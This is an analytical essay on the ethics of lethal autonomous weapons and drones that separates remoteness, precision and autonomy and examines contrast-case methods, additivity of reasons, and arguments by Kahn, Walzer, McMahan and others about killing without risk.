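# Remoteness, precision and autonomy in arguments about delegating harm to AI

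## What remoteness, precision and autonomy are

Lethal autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once a person has switched them on, find and attack targets without further human input. Critics call them "killer robots". Some are old. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts among them mines, the close-in guns that ships use against missiles, and certain drones that circle until a target appears (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). Governments have argued about limits for more than a decade. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines such weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, countries agreed on a route towards an international agreement to regulate them, according to The New Indian Express's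 *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Software that hurts people without a weapon, by disabling their computers, closing their accounts or stopping their benefits, raises similar worries.

A typical argument against killer robots runs roughly like this:

> Killer robots let a state kill from thousands of miles away, at no risk to its own soldiers. They hunt down chosen individuals, as an assassin would. So a machine decides who lives and dies, and no machine should have that power.

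"Thousands of miles away" describes distance. "At no risk" shifts to the attacker's safety, which often goes with distance but is a separate matter. "Chosen individuals" shifts to targeting, and "deciding" to the absence of human judgment. The largest gap in the argument is at the word "so", because neither distance nor careful targeting implies that a machine decided anything. A drone pilot in Nevada who watches a man for a week and then fires at him fits everything before "so" and nothing after it. A landmine fits little of what comes before "so", but no person decides whom it kills.

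Scholarly writing also conflates remoteness, precision and autonomy. Mary Manjikian's *A Typology of Arguments about Drone Ethics* (2017), a study for the U.S. Army War College, sorts the objections that activists and academics raise against drones. Her list of troubling technical features includes precision, which leads to charges of assassination, and the enemy's inability to strike back, which leads to charges of cruelty. In the same discussion, she asks whether technology can ever stand in for a human's moral conduct and places the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots among the opponents of drones, even though a human makes every decision to fire when a drone has a pilot.

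The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus makes a subtler move of this kind in *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017), a post on the ICRC's blog. He moves from the drone operator to the programmer of an autonomous weapon as if the programmer were farther away, though the programmer could be standing next to the weapon. He then separates four things that "distance" can mean, which fixes the problem.

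### Remoteness

Geographical distance is physical distance, such as the miles between a drone operator and a target. Psychological distance is how far the killer feels from the killing. Leveringhaus illustrates it with Hannah Arendt's contrast between a man who sets out to murder his old aunt and the Nazis who built the death camps and thought of themselves as getting on with a job. Geographical distance may encourage psychological distance, but each can occur without the other. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, people hacked to death neighbours whom they called cockroaches, and some drone operators thousands of miles from the battlefield report post-traumatic stress.

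Causal distance is the number of steps and other people between an act and the harm. A general who watches his troops carry out his order is some steps away from the killing even though he sees it happen. Temporal distance is the delay between the act and the harm. A landmine that a soldier buries today may kill someone in twenty years. A long causal chain can still be fast. Leveringhaus gives the example of the American nuclear deterrent, which can go through its whole chain of command within minutes.

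In what follows, remoteness means only geographical distance. Other senses also matter, especially causal distance. Leveringhaus points out that in a long enough causal chain, everyone may contribute a little to a crime without anyone contributing enough to answer for it. This is one way to get a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which someone ought to answer but for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. But everyone in such a chain can work in the same building, so the problem doesn't depend on geographical distance.

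Remoteness is physical distance between the person who causes a harm and the person who suffers it. As a yes-or-no test, a harm is remote if, when the person who causes it performs the last act it requires of them, the place where it will occur is beyond their unaided sight and hearing. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, as any cut-off on a continuous scale must be, but the choice of moment is less so. A soldier who buries a mine is standing where it will explode. She may be on another continent by the time it does, but it was time that separated her from the victim, and counting that as remoteness would bring temporal distance back into the definition.

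Immunity is the harming side's freedom from being harmed in return. Leveringhaus notes that distance gives different degrees of safety, since a drone operator may be out of the target's reach while an archer may well be within bowshot of another archer. Artillery crews are remote from the people they shell but still have to fear the other side's guns. A soldier who shoots an unarmed, bathing enemy from twenty metres is close to him but runs almost no risk from him. An objection to one-sided killing therefore applies to that soldier and may not apply to the gunners, even though they are farther from their targets.

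### Precision

Precision is selective targeting, in which harm falls on chosen people or things and little on others. It has three layers, and an attack can succeed at one and fail at another. Weapon accuracy means the shot lands where the attacker aimed it. Limited spread means the damage stays there and doesn't reach, for example, the house next door. Correct selection means the person or thing aimed at actually meets the standard for being a target.

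The last is the easiest to overlook, because it can't be seen from the explosion. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A missile that hit the bus dead centre and left the cars on either side untouched would be accurate and its effects would be contained, but it would have destroyed something that nobody was entitled to attack.

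A weapon that finds its own targets works from a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC's position paper distinguishes whether the profile describes a lawful target, whether the sensors detect what the profile describes, and whether the strike hits what the system selected. A sensor might mistake a tractor for a tank, but even a weapon with perfect sensors would select civilians if its profile were "man with a rifle" and it were used in a district where shepherds carry rifles.

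Harm is precise if it hits the people or things chosen, does not spread beyond them, and strikes proper targets. Where no person picks the individual target, "chosen" can only mean that the target fits the description people gave the system.

Separating the layers also explains why critics seem to attack precision from opposite sides. In Manjikian's typology, precise weapons cause concern because they make targeted killing easy, which assumes that they are accurate. The typology also includes the claim that drones can tell soldiers from civilians, which makes them an ethical advance for those who believe it and an added danger for those who do not. That dispute is about whether the right targets are selected, so test-range figures for how close a missile lands to its aim point cannot settle it.

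### Autonomy

A system is autonomous if, once a person has started it, it determines whom or what to harm, and when, without further human choice. This requires no intelligence, so a pressure plate wired to explosive qualifies. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, distinguishes the fear of a "machine mind" with its own ideas about whom to hurt from the fear of a "missing human" who has no part in the decision. Autonomy means only that the human is missing from the decision.

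Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon does nothing until a person acts. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives a pistol as the simplest example. With a human on the loop, the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

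The entry acknowledges that the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is a matter of degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but while it is on, the gun selects and fires at anything that moves in its zone. People can supervise the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, but they react far more slowly than the machines do. The Pentagon's 2023 definition of autonomous weapons, which DefenseScoop quotes in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes systems that an operator can override, provided they can select and engage targets without further input.

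We can therefore test for autonomy by asking whether, if everyone did nothing after switching the system on, it would still harm a target that no person had picked. The answer is yes for Phalanx, with or without a supervisor, and clearly yes for a mine. It is no for a cruise missile flying to coordinates that an officer typed in, however sophisticated its steering. The ICRC likewise excludes weapons whose only autonomy is in navigating or locking on to a target already set.

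The test is wider than some official definitions. The earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not apply to mines or cyberspace systems, both of which can pass the test. The test also classifies uses of a system, whereas the new United Nations text classifies the machines themselves. The chair of the expert group told delegates in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on every attack. Used that way, the Altius is not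 autonomous in the sense used here, but a change of orders could make it autonomous without any change to the hardware.

Some cases are hard to classify. The Pentagon classes a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it attacks a specific group of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that has scattered for cover by the time they arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether a person selected those tanks. The UN chair distinguished a formation that the attackers themselves identified from a class of objects within which the system chooses. The tanks were an identified formation when the drones were sent, but once scattered they are close to being a class of objects.

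Harm also counts as autonomous when a person gives it only nominal approval, a sign-off too quick or too poorly informed to count as a decision. Suppose software proposes each target and a person must click before the harm occurs. The person has formally chosen the target, but the approval is nominal if they have only a few seconds and see only a name and a score. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* sets out what real control may require: a system that works at human speed, and a user who sufficiently understands both the system and the surroundings in which it operates. How many seconds are too few will depend on the case, and people will disagree about it.

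But a person can really make the decision and still act badly. Conroy argues that people in the loop meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has enabled in current conflicts, and that the AI did exactly what they asked.

### The eight combinations

Three yes-or-no properties give eight combinations, and each has at least a rough example.

| | A person decides | Autonomous |
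|---|---|---|
| **Near, precise** | A sniper shoots an enemy officer at close range | A tank's protection system shoots down an incoming rocket (*hard to fill if the target is a person*) |
| **Near, not precise** | A soldier throws a grenade into a crowded room | A soldier buries a mine on a footpath |
| **Remote, precise** | A drone crew fires a small guided missile at a commander they have identified | A Harpy drone searches for an enemy radar and destroys it (*hard to fill if the target is a person*) |
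| **Remote, not precise** | Gunners fire unguided long-range shells into a town | Rockets scatter mines over a distant valley |

Placing a strike in one of the precise cells assumes that its target was a proper one. If the drone crew is given the wrong man as a target, their strike no longer belongs in its cell, even though the weapon is the same. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, already looked for its own targets.

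Both awkward cells combine precision with autonomy. Rockets and radars are military by nature, so a weapon can identify them from a general description fairly safely. People are harder to identify as lawful targets, because a soldier who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected at that moment but may look much the same to a sensor. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful harm, and it wants them banned. Some think machines could eventually do better than soldiers here, and Conroy agrees that this is technically possible if militaries invest in it. The two cells are marked in the table because an uncontested example is hard to find, though there could be one.

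Some neighbouring cells, such as those for the buried mine and the scattered mines, are nearly contrast cases, meaning pairs that differ in only one respect. Other combinations may show an interaction, a moral effect that two properties have together but neither has alone.

### The rules of war, and harm outside war

Two rules of war come up throughout these debates. Distinction forbids attacking civilians, and proportionality forbids incidental harm to civilians that is excessive relative to the military gain. Neither rule refers to distance, and Leveringhaus observes that the thousands of miles between a drone operator and the target are in themselves legally irrelevant. But autonomy complicates compliance because, as the ICRC explains, a user who does not know which object will trigger a strike, or when, has to judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the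 whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

Precision overlaps with both rules but differs from each. Unguided shells that fall on a tank column in an empty desert are imprecise but break neither rule. A small missile that kills a sentry and the child beside him affects a very small area, but the child's death may still be excessive relative to what the attacker gained.

Outside war, the harms are different. A cyber operation can destroy data or cut off a service, such as a hospital's records or a town's electricity. A platform that moderates content can close an account, and its owner may lose an audience or livelihood. A welfare agency can stop a payment or demand repayment of a debt. The same tests apply with little change. If an agency's program stops a benefit unless a clerk intervenes, the harm is remote and autonomous, but it is precise only if the claimant was ineligible.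 Distinction and proportionality are rules of war and do not govern that case, so the standard for correct selection has to come from the benefit statute or, for a closed account, from the platform's own rules. The agency is nearly immune from retaliation in kind, since a claimant cannot stop its income. Unlike death, many of these losses can be reversed, but back payment does not return a flat that a tenant lost while the benefit was stopped.

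## Testing one property at a time

Philosophers use contrast cases to find out whether a single property matters morally. They describe two situations that are identical except that only one has the property, and then judge both. If one seems worse, the property must be responsible, because nothing else differs.

The best-known pair of cases comes from a dispute about euthanasia. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts, the philosopher James Rachels asked readers in 1975 to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing in itself is no worse than letting die.

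To test remoteness, we might compare two cases. In both, a soldier behind armoured glass watches an enemy commander on a screen for an hour, then presses a button that fires a fixed gun. In the first, she is thirty metres from the commander and could see him by looking up. In the second, she is on another continent. The picture, the gun, the hour of watching and her safety are the same in both. Anyone who finds the second killing worse objects to distance. If they don't find it worse, whatever bothered them about drones was probably something other than distance.

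Real cases tend to differ in several properties at once. A drone strike differs from an infantry raid in distance, in the danger to the attacker, and in how long the attacker can watch before deciding. Even Rachels's pair may differ in more than one property. According to the encyclopedia, Scott Hill objected that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith never had the option of merely letting the boy die.

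In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill offers two stricter definitions of a proper pair. The first requires the cases to be as similar as they can be, given that only one has the property. The second also lets them differ in whatever the property itself brings about. Under the second, the distant soldier could be safer than the near one, as long as distance made her safer. The pair would then test remoteness and immunity together, so the armoured glass is there to satisfy the first definition.

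### Three kinds of objection

Targeted killing is the planned killing of a particular person, often a terrorist suspect far from any battlefield. People associate it with drones, but armies also use remotely controlled weapons in ordinary combat, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan notes in his *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* (2012). So an objection to targeted killing is not necessarily an objection to the weapons. But McMahan adds that remote weapons make targeted killing safer and easier to win political support for, which counts against them if targeted killing is objectionable.

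No contrast case about a single killing could show that, because the complaint is about how many killings there will be. Objections to a property therefore need sorting before anyone tests them.

An *intrinsic objection* holds that the property is wrong in itself. One example is the view that nobody may kill without sharing the risk, though that view objects to immunity from risk. A *tendency objection* holds that the property tends to cause some wrong, which the people using it may not want. McMahan describes weapons programmed to spare anyone they identify as a civilian. Enemy soldiers respond by getting rid of whatever marks them as soldiers, the weapons stop firing at anyone, and the army using them has to reprogram them to be less discriminating. A *facilitation objection* holds that the property makes some other wrong easier for people inclined to commit it. McMahan's example is a government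 that wants to fight an unjust war and would normally have to persuade a great many soldiers that the war was just. With enough weapons that launch themselves and pick their own targets, it could fight without persuading them.

The three kinds of objection need different evidence. An intrinsic objection to a property holds on its own if two cases that differ only in that property still differ morally when the other properties are absent and the consequences are equal. Such an objection should apply even to a single killing that nobody ever hears about.

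A tendency objection, which says that a property makes some wrong more likely, needs evidence of how often that wrong happens. An invented pair of killings cannot provide it, because whoever invents them also decides how they turn out. The objection holds for that property alone if the wrong happens more often with the property than without it when the other two properties are absent. Experiments that vary one factor and records of real use can both help test this.

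A facilitation objection requires that the other act be wrong on independent grounds and that the property make people more willing to do it. Either condition can fail. McMahan himself sees little moral difference between using a drone to kill Taliban members who are not fighting at the time and using it in the same area to kill al-Qaeda members preparing an attack. He also thinks targeted killing may sometimes be necessary to defend the innocent, and where it is justified, making it easier is not grounds for objection. The property may also make good acts easier. McMahan allows that remote weapons could reduce reluctance to fight justified wars, especially humanitarian interventions, while also weakening the deterrence of aggression. A facilitation objection has to show that the weaker deterrence outweighs the greater willingness to fight justified wars.

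### Kagan's objection to the method

Suppose most people see no difference between the near soldier and the distant one. Kagan (1988) argued in *The additive fallacy* that we can't validly infer from a comparison like this that distance never matters.

One sign of trouble is that different pairs of cases support opposite conclusions about the same property. Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, describes a mountain rescuer driving two injured people to hospital. In one version, a boulder is rolling towards a trapped man, and the rescuer could save him only by stopping so long that the two passengers would die. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and the only way through is to push it onto the trapped man. In both versions, the rescuer must choose between one life and two. It seems permissible to drive past the man but not to crush him, so this pair suggests that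 killing is harder to justify than letting die, while the bathtub pair suggests that there is no difference.

According to Kagan, people who argue from contrast cases assume that a factor that matters anywhere must make the same difference everywhere. That would be true if the moral status of an act were a sum to which each factor contributed a fixed amount. But there is no obvious reason why it should be a sum. Some factors might multiply an act's wrongness instead of adding to it. A factor that doubled wrongness would have no effect on an act that was not otherwise wrong, so a pair of cases built around such an act would not reveal that the factor matters. Frances Kamm, another philosopher, defends a similar principle, that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

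If Kagan is right, a pair of cases in which distance makes no difference shows only that distance doesn't matter in that pair. The soldier in the example decides to fire, and distance might still matter in cases where nobody decides. A positive result is more useful, because finding that a property makes a difference in one well-controlled pair establishes that it sometimes matters.

Hill instead thinks that when verdicts conflict, at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken. He is suspicious of pairs of cases in which a coin toss decides whether the villain kills or lets die. He argues that conspicuous luck stops people from seeing differences they would otherwise see, as when two drivers are equally drunk but only one happens to hit a family. Coin-toss pairs would then look equal whether or not killing is worse. His opponents' explanation is that news coverage of murders has taught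 people to think worse of killing. Hill answers that the media may cover murders because people already think them worse. He may well be right about the coin tosses, but when he says that one intuition must be mistaken, he assumes that the property has the same importance in every context, which Kagan denies.

Choosing which cases to compare is also difficult. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's remark that two wines may taste the same once both are mixed with green persimmon juice, and the greed in the bathtub cases may similarly hide a moral difference between killing and letting die. Warren Quinn argued that the claim about killing is that it is harder to justify, and two wholly unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been harder to justify. By the same reasoning, comparing a massacre by drone with a massacre by rifle is a poor test of whether distance matters. A better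 test would start with a strike that is barely justified when the attacker is near, because a small extra objection could make it unjustified.

### Whether reasons add up

Some people defend addition, partly because it fits the familiar picture of weighing reasons on a pair of scales. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling (2021) attacks a version in which each factor has a weight, *w*, and counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent. An act is permissible if the weighted total is above zero or, on a more lenient variant, at least zero.

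Keeling points out that some conclusions need two factors together, while others need only one. A man meeting a secret agent in a pub should believe that the woman in the corner is the agent only if she has both the grey trenchcoat and the badge he was told to expect. But a shopper who wants baked beans and a purple scarf has enough reason to enter a shop that sells either.

The model cannot handle both the trenchcoat case and the shopping case. The total is *w*₁ − *w*₂ when only the first factor is present and *w*₂ − *w*₁ when only the second is. One is the negative of the other, so they cannot both be above zero or both below it. But both totals should fail in the trenchcoat case and both should pass in the shopping case. The model can treat the two totals alike only if both are exactly zero. If a zero total counts as a pass, the model is right only about the shopping case, and if it counts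 as a fail, only about the trenchcoat case.

Additivists can reply that such examples list the wrong reasons. Keeling considers a bomb that explodes only if two switches are in opposite positions, with a villain heading for each switch. There is reason to panic if one villain gets through, but not if both do, and no pair of weights can produce that result. The additivist says that the real reason to panic is the explosion, a single reason, and that the model applies only to ultimate reasons like this. Keeling responds with honesty and justice, which the additivist Roger Crisp counts as ultimate. In his examples, a witness should make a statement only if it is both honest and just, whereas either is enough reason for someone to tell a friend about a mix-up that swapped their exam grades. Keeling concedes that, without an agreed list of ultimate reasons, additivists can always deny that honesty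 and justice are ultimate.

Another repair adds a constant to the total. Keeling finds this suspicious because nothing in ordinary deliberation seems to correspond to the constant. But in the case of killing, it corresponds to the heavy standing reason against killing. His theorem also covers only cases where the background reasons balance out. If missing factors add nothing to the total, an additive model can require two justifications when the standing reason against an act is heavy and only one when it is light. The dilemma is therefore weaker evidence against adding up the wrongs of harming people than against adding up reasons in general.

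*The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) defends addition by stating it more carefully. Brown says Kagan refuted only a naive version, on which the value of two things together is the sum of their values. That rule counts any overlap twice. Applied to a thing and itself, it implies that the thing is worth double its own value, which is possible only if its value is zero. Brown's corrected rule adds only the part of the second thing that does not overlap the first. He then proves that, whatever values someone assigns to complete situations, there are values for the parts that sum to them. His example is a view taken from Kant, that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. The corrected rule allows this view, which the naive rule excludes.

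But a rule that allows this cannot support the inference Kagan attacked. If happiness can add to the total in one case and subtract from it in another, additivity does not justify applying a verdict about one pair of cases to another pair.

Maguire and Snedegar also address overlap in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, where they defend the weighing of reasons by letting only "load-bearing" reasons contribute separate weight. This restriction is useful when someone is listing complaints about drones. If the attacker was safe only because of the distance, "It was done from far away" and "the attacker was perfectly safe" may be a single complaint counted twice.

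### Testing properties in pairs

Suppose someone could score how wrong a particular harm is. The numbers here are invented.

| | A person decides | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | 0 | 2 |
| **Remote** | 1 | 6 |

Remoteness alone scores 1 and autonomy alone scores 2, so if they simply added up, the two together would score 3. They score 6. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects: 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. (If the near case with a person deciding had not scored zero, its score would have to be added back.)

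Remoteness adds 1 when tested in the left-hand column and 4 when tested in the right-hand column. An automatic gun illustrates one way this could happen. A guard standing beside the gun can pull a child out of its path, and a distant operator who fires by hand can hold fire. If the gun fires by itself and everyone responsible is a thousand miles away, nobody can pull the child away and nobody may be in time to stop the gun from firing. That would be a tendency objection to combining remoteness and autonomy, and a much weaker objection to either property alone.

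The scores could also have been 0, 0, 0 and 3, with the 3 for the case that has both properties. Both single-property tests would then find nothing, and someone who stopped there would judge the practice acceptable even though combining the properties made it wrong. Pairs of properties therefore need testing too. Remoteness, precision and autonomy make three pairs, and a further effect could appear only when all three are present, so a full test needs all eight combinations.

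Interactions can be negative too. Heat and rain are each reasons not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because the rain makes the heat more bearable. Similarly, if autonomy is wrong partly because it endangers bystanders, precision might remove that danger.

Brown notes that adding values in this way requires a scale on which one thing can be twice as good as another, and it is controversial whether value has one. If people can only rank the four cases from least to most wrong, then 0, 1, 2 and 3 describe their ranking as well as 0, 1, 2 and 6 do, but only the second set shows an interaction. Two patterns are good evidence of an interaction even without numbers. A property may make no difference in one setting and a clear difference in another, or it may make things worse in one setting and better in another, as happiness does in the Kantian example.

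### Idealised cases and real drone policy

The example of soldiers behind armoured glass is very different from actual drone programmes, and some philosophers think that such examples do harm. Di Nucci complains in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* that his colleagues imagine a perfect weapon, which strikes precisely and keeps its users safe, and so misread the politics of its use.

Di Nucci's main example is an argument about drones, which he divides into four claims: drones reduce the attacker's casualties, drones make war more likely, they make war more likely because they reduce casualties, and making war more likely is not necessarily bad, since some wars are humanitarian interventions. The first two claims could be true even if the third is false. Di Nucci notes that President Obama, defending drone strikes in a 2013 speech, warned that conventional operations would make Americans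 look like an occupying army. Drone strikes are also harder for journalists to cover and not subject to all the same procedures. Any of these differences could make force easier to use even if drones saved no soldiers.

This is a good criticism of the casualty argument, but Di Nucci reaches it by separating factors. He asks whether drones would still make war easier if they saved no soldiers, which holds the rest of the policy fixed and varies one thing. His example does show that the factor a philosopher isolates may not be the one that influences governments, and only evidence about governments can settle whether it is.

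The complaint has more force against people who treat a verdict on an idealised case as a verdict on a policy. McMahan agrees that remote weapons are simply good in the hands of soldiers fighting a just war, because they protect those soldiers, but he adds that nobody can restrict the weapons to such soldiers. His first point answers an intrinsic objection but not facilitation objections, which depend on who will actually have the weapons and how they will use them. An idealised case deliberately leaves those facts out.

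## Remoteness and harm without risk

Not everyone accepts McMahan's view that remote weapons are simply good in the hands of soldiers fighting a just war. Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2002 that safety from the enemy undermines a soldier's permission to kill. Other critics say that remote weapons endanger civilians, leave the enemy unable to fight back or make force too easy to use. These objections may be about distance, but they may also be about the attacker's immunity or how little money or political support an attack requires.

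### Mutual risk as a licence to kill

In McMahan's reconstruction, Kahn's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Soldiers don't choose which wars to fight in, or whether to fight, so those on both sides are morally innocent.
2. One innocent soldier may kill another only in self-defence, where each puts the other at risk.
3. A soldier whom the enemy cannot reach is not defending himself.
4. So that soldier lacks the ordinary permission to kill in war.

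Kahn's argument still allows the stronger side to act. According to Simpson (2015), he thinks its soldiers must approach their opponents roughly as police do, who may not shoot someone merely for belonging to the other side.

The third premise concerns immunity from risk, so a well-hidden sniper a hundred metres from his target fails Kahn's test, while distant gunners within reach of enemy guns pass it. The test also allows soldiers to defend their comrades. France's first drone strike, in late 2019, supported French commandos under attack by men on motorbikes in central Mali (Enemark 2023, *Moralities of Drone Violence*). Kahn's principle would seem to permit that strike even if the crew had been in Paris.

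France stationed its drone crews abroad, partly because many French officers share Kahn's intuition. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *Not so remote drone warfare*, reports that they worked from Bagram in Afghanistan between 2009 and 2012 and from Niamey in Niger from 2013. A test in 2014 showed that France could fly its drones from home, but some in the army thought that drone pilots had no right to kill because they did not risk their own lives. There were also practical reasons, such as the need for more crews if they were based at home, where they are not available around the clock.

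The crews in Niamey were remote from the people they killed, but rockets or small explosive drones could have hit their base. That risk probably does not satisfy Kahn's principle. Jeangène Vilmer acknowledges that the person under the drone cannot strike back at its crew. If the principle requires danger from the person killed, moving the crews to Niger makes no difference. If danger from the wider war is enough, a crew in Nevada might satisfy it too, since terrorists could attack its members at home, and the principle would then exclude little.

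McMahan's main objection is that Kahn's principle would forbid rescues. Soldiers who go abroad to stop a massacre are under no threat from the killers until they interfere, so self-defence cannot justify their first shot, whatever weapon they use. They would have to wait until the killers attacked them, which might never happen. Kahn allows intervention where the local parties are already using force against each other on roughly equal terms, but a defenceless people facing genocide does not meet that condition.

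Kahn's idea of policing partly answers McMahan's objection. Men who are murdering villagers are not innocent, and a police officer may shoot a murderer to save a victim without being in danger herself. Statman (2014), in *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War*, takes Kahn's view to imply that only law-enforcement bodies could deal with humanitarian crises. But rescuers facing an army would probably have to kill conscripts who guard its roads and radar stations and have murdered nobody. Kahn counts those conscripts as innocent, so he must still either forbid many rescues or find another reason why soldiers may kill them.

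Statman also argues that an objection to drones should not condemn weapons that nearly everyone accepts, unless the person making it is prepared to come close to pacifism. Crews who fire cruise missiles or long-range artillery often face almost no risk either, so Kahn's argument would apply to them too. Kahn could accept this, since he objects to riskless war and not to drones in particular, but he would then have to condemn much of ordinary modern warfare.

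M. Shane Riza, a US Air Force pilot, holds that shared danger gives soldiers on both sides a moral right to kill each other. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, the philosopher van der Linden (2016) replies that if a drone strike is wrong because it belongs to an unjust campaign, the operator would not make the killing right by doing it in a gunfight instead. This is a good reply to the claim that shared risk is enough to justify killing, but it doesn't address whether shared risk is necessary. A risk-based objection to drones depends on shared risk being necessary, and McMahan's rescue case disputes that.

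### Walzer and the shifting of risk onto civilians

In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia to stop its forces' attacks on Albanians in Kosovo. The pilots flew so high that troops on the ground posed effectively no threat to them, and the governments involved wanted it that way to head off opposition at home, according to The Brooklyn Rail (2016). The pilots had this protection even though they were aboard their aircraft rather than controlling them remotely.

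The philosopher Michael Walzer wrote that year, "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die." He added that NATO's leaders could not treat "those lives" as expendable and "these" as not. McMahan finds the passage obscure and offers two readings. If "those lives" include Serbian soldiers, Walzer is objecting to a judgment that every soldier makes when he tries to kill an enemy and stay alive. On the other reading, Walzer means that soldiers may not reduce their own risk by putting civilians at greater risk. Keeping every soldier out of danger sometimes puts civilians at greater risk, and in those cases soldiers must accept danger or call off the attack.

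The second reading fits Walzer's earlier work. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022) explains that Walzer had long held that soldiers must try to reduce civilian deaths, not just avoid intending them, and must accept more risk to themselves, within limits, to do so. The Kosovo war killed about 500 civilians and no NATO personnel. Only about 35 percent of the bombs and missiles were guided, and the military ethicist Martin Cook said the attacks would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk.

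McMahan largely accepts this version, with two exceptions. Some civilians may be liable to a share of the harm, for example because they are collaborating with the soldiers under attack. And the people an intervention is meant to rescue can fairly bear some of its risks.

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School, seems to hold the opposite view. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes, anyone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must, other things being equal, choose means that don't violate justice, make the world worse or expose that person to potentially lethal risk. Such risk is acceptable only if it helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means could not. Strawser concludes that commanders have a duty to protect their people by using drones in justified operations, as long as this doesn't stop those people from acting justly.

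Strawser and Walzer disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If a pilot has to fly low to find out whether a building is a school, justice may require the risk, so Strawser's principle doesn't forbid it. If flying low wouldn't help the pilot find out, Walzer has no reason to demand it. There is a real conflict with Asa Kasher, who, as Williams (2015) reports in *Distant intimacy*, thinks states must use technology to protect their soldiers even when this increases the risk to "enemy civilians".

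Drones weaken the trade-off that made Kosovo troubling. Olsthoorn notes that because nobody is on board, a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and send back detailed pictures, which may reduce the danger to both the crew and bystanders. Someone who insisted on a crewed aircraft might be endangering both groups just to prove their valour.

Ground troops are another alternative to drones. Hall, in *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, repeats the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's comparison of a drone's Hellfire missile, which kills within about 15 metres, with a grenade, which kills within about 3. The missile's lethal area is therefore about 25 times as large. Soldiers would have to go in person to use the grenade, and Chamayou thinks this is why defenders of drones overlook the comparison. But the comparison isn't decisive, since the soldiers may have to fight their way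 in and out. Van der Linden, who opposes the American strikes in Pakistan, agrees that ground troops there would have killed more civilians than the drones did.

Remote crews may also endanger civilians at home. Van der Linden points out that American crews at Creech Air Force Base, near Las Vegas, mix with civilians before and after work, so an attack on the crews could kill many others. He suggests moving the control stations away from towns or, better, much closer to the targets. Moving them away from towns would leave the crews as remote as before, so the problem seems to be where they live rather than their distance from the people they attack.

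Soldiers can shift risk onto civilians at any range. Gunners do it when they shell a town from far away because approaching it is dangerous, and infantrymen do it when they throw a grenade into a room without checking who is inside. Walzer objects to soldiers making themselves safer by putting civilians at greater risk, and fighting from a distance is one way they can do this.

### Reciprocity and the chance to surrender

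People disliked killing from safety long before there were drones. Jeangène Vilmer notes that the ancient Greeks associated archery with cowardice, that a church council banned the use of bows and crossbows against Christians in 1139, and that a British admiral called submarines "unfair, underhand, and damned un-British" in 1901. Statman argues that anyone who accepts machine guns, submarines and jets cannot rule out drones as unfair. This history makes it hard to present the complaint as specific to drones, though it doesn't prove that the complaint was ever mistaken.

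Williams calls the demand for a fair fight naive and offers a different explanation of the unease. Much recent philosophy of war holds that people become legitimate targets through their own choices. In ordinary combat they can reverse those choices by surrendering or withdrawing, and until then they can fight back. A drone crew singles out one person, often after long surveillance. By targeting him, the crew treats him as responsible for his choices, but it leaves him unable to surrender, withdraw or fight back.

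Williams denies that the distance between operator and target at the moment of attack is what matters. He accepts that nobody can surrender to a B-52 bomber either, but bomber crews do not claim to have judged each person they kill. By that reasoning, the same objection applies to a hidden sniper who has watched an officer all morning from a hundred metres away, but not to gunners who shell a grid reference, because they have singled nobody out.

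He also argues that drones take away their targets' right to defend themselves against unjust attack. This seems too strong. People can have a right to resist without having the means, and Williams concedes that the defenders of Hiroshima had no way to stop the plane that dropped the atomic bomb. The bombing may well have been wrong, but their inability to shoot the plane down doesn't seem to be the reason.

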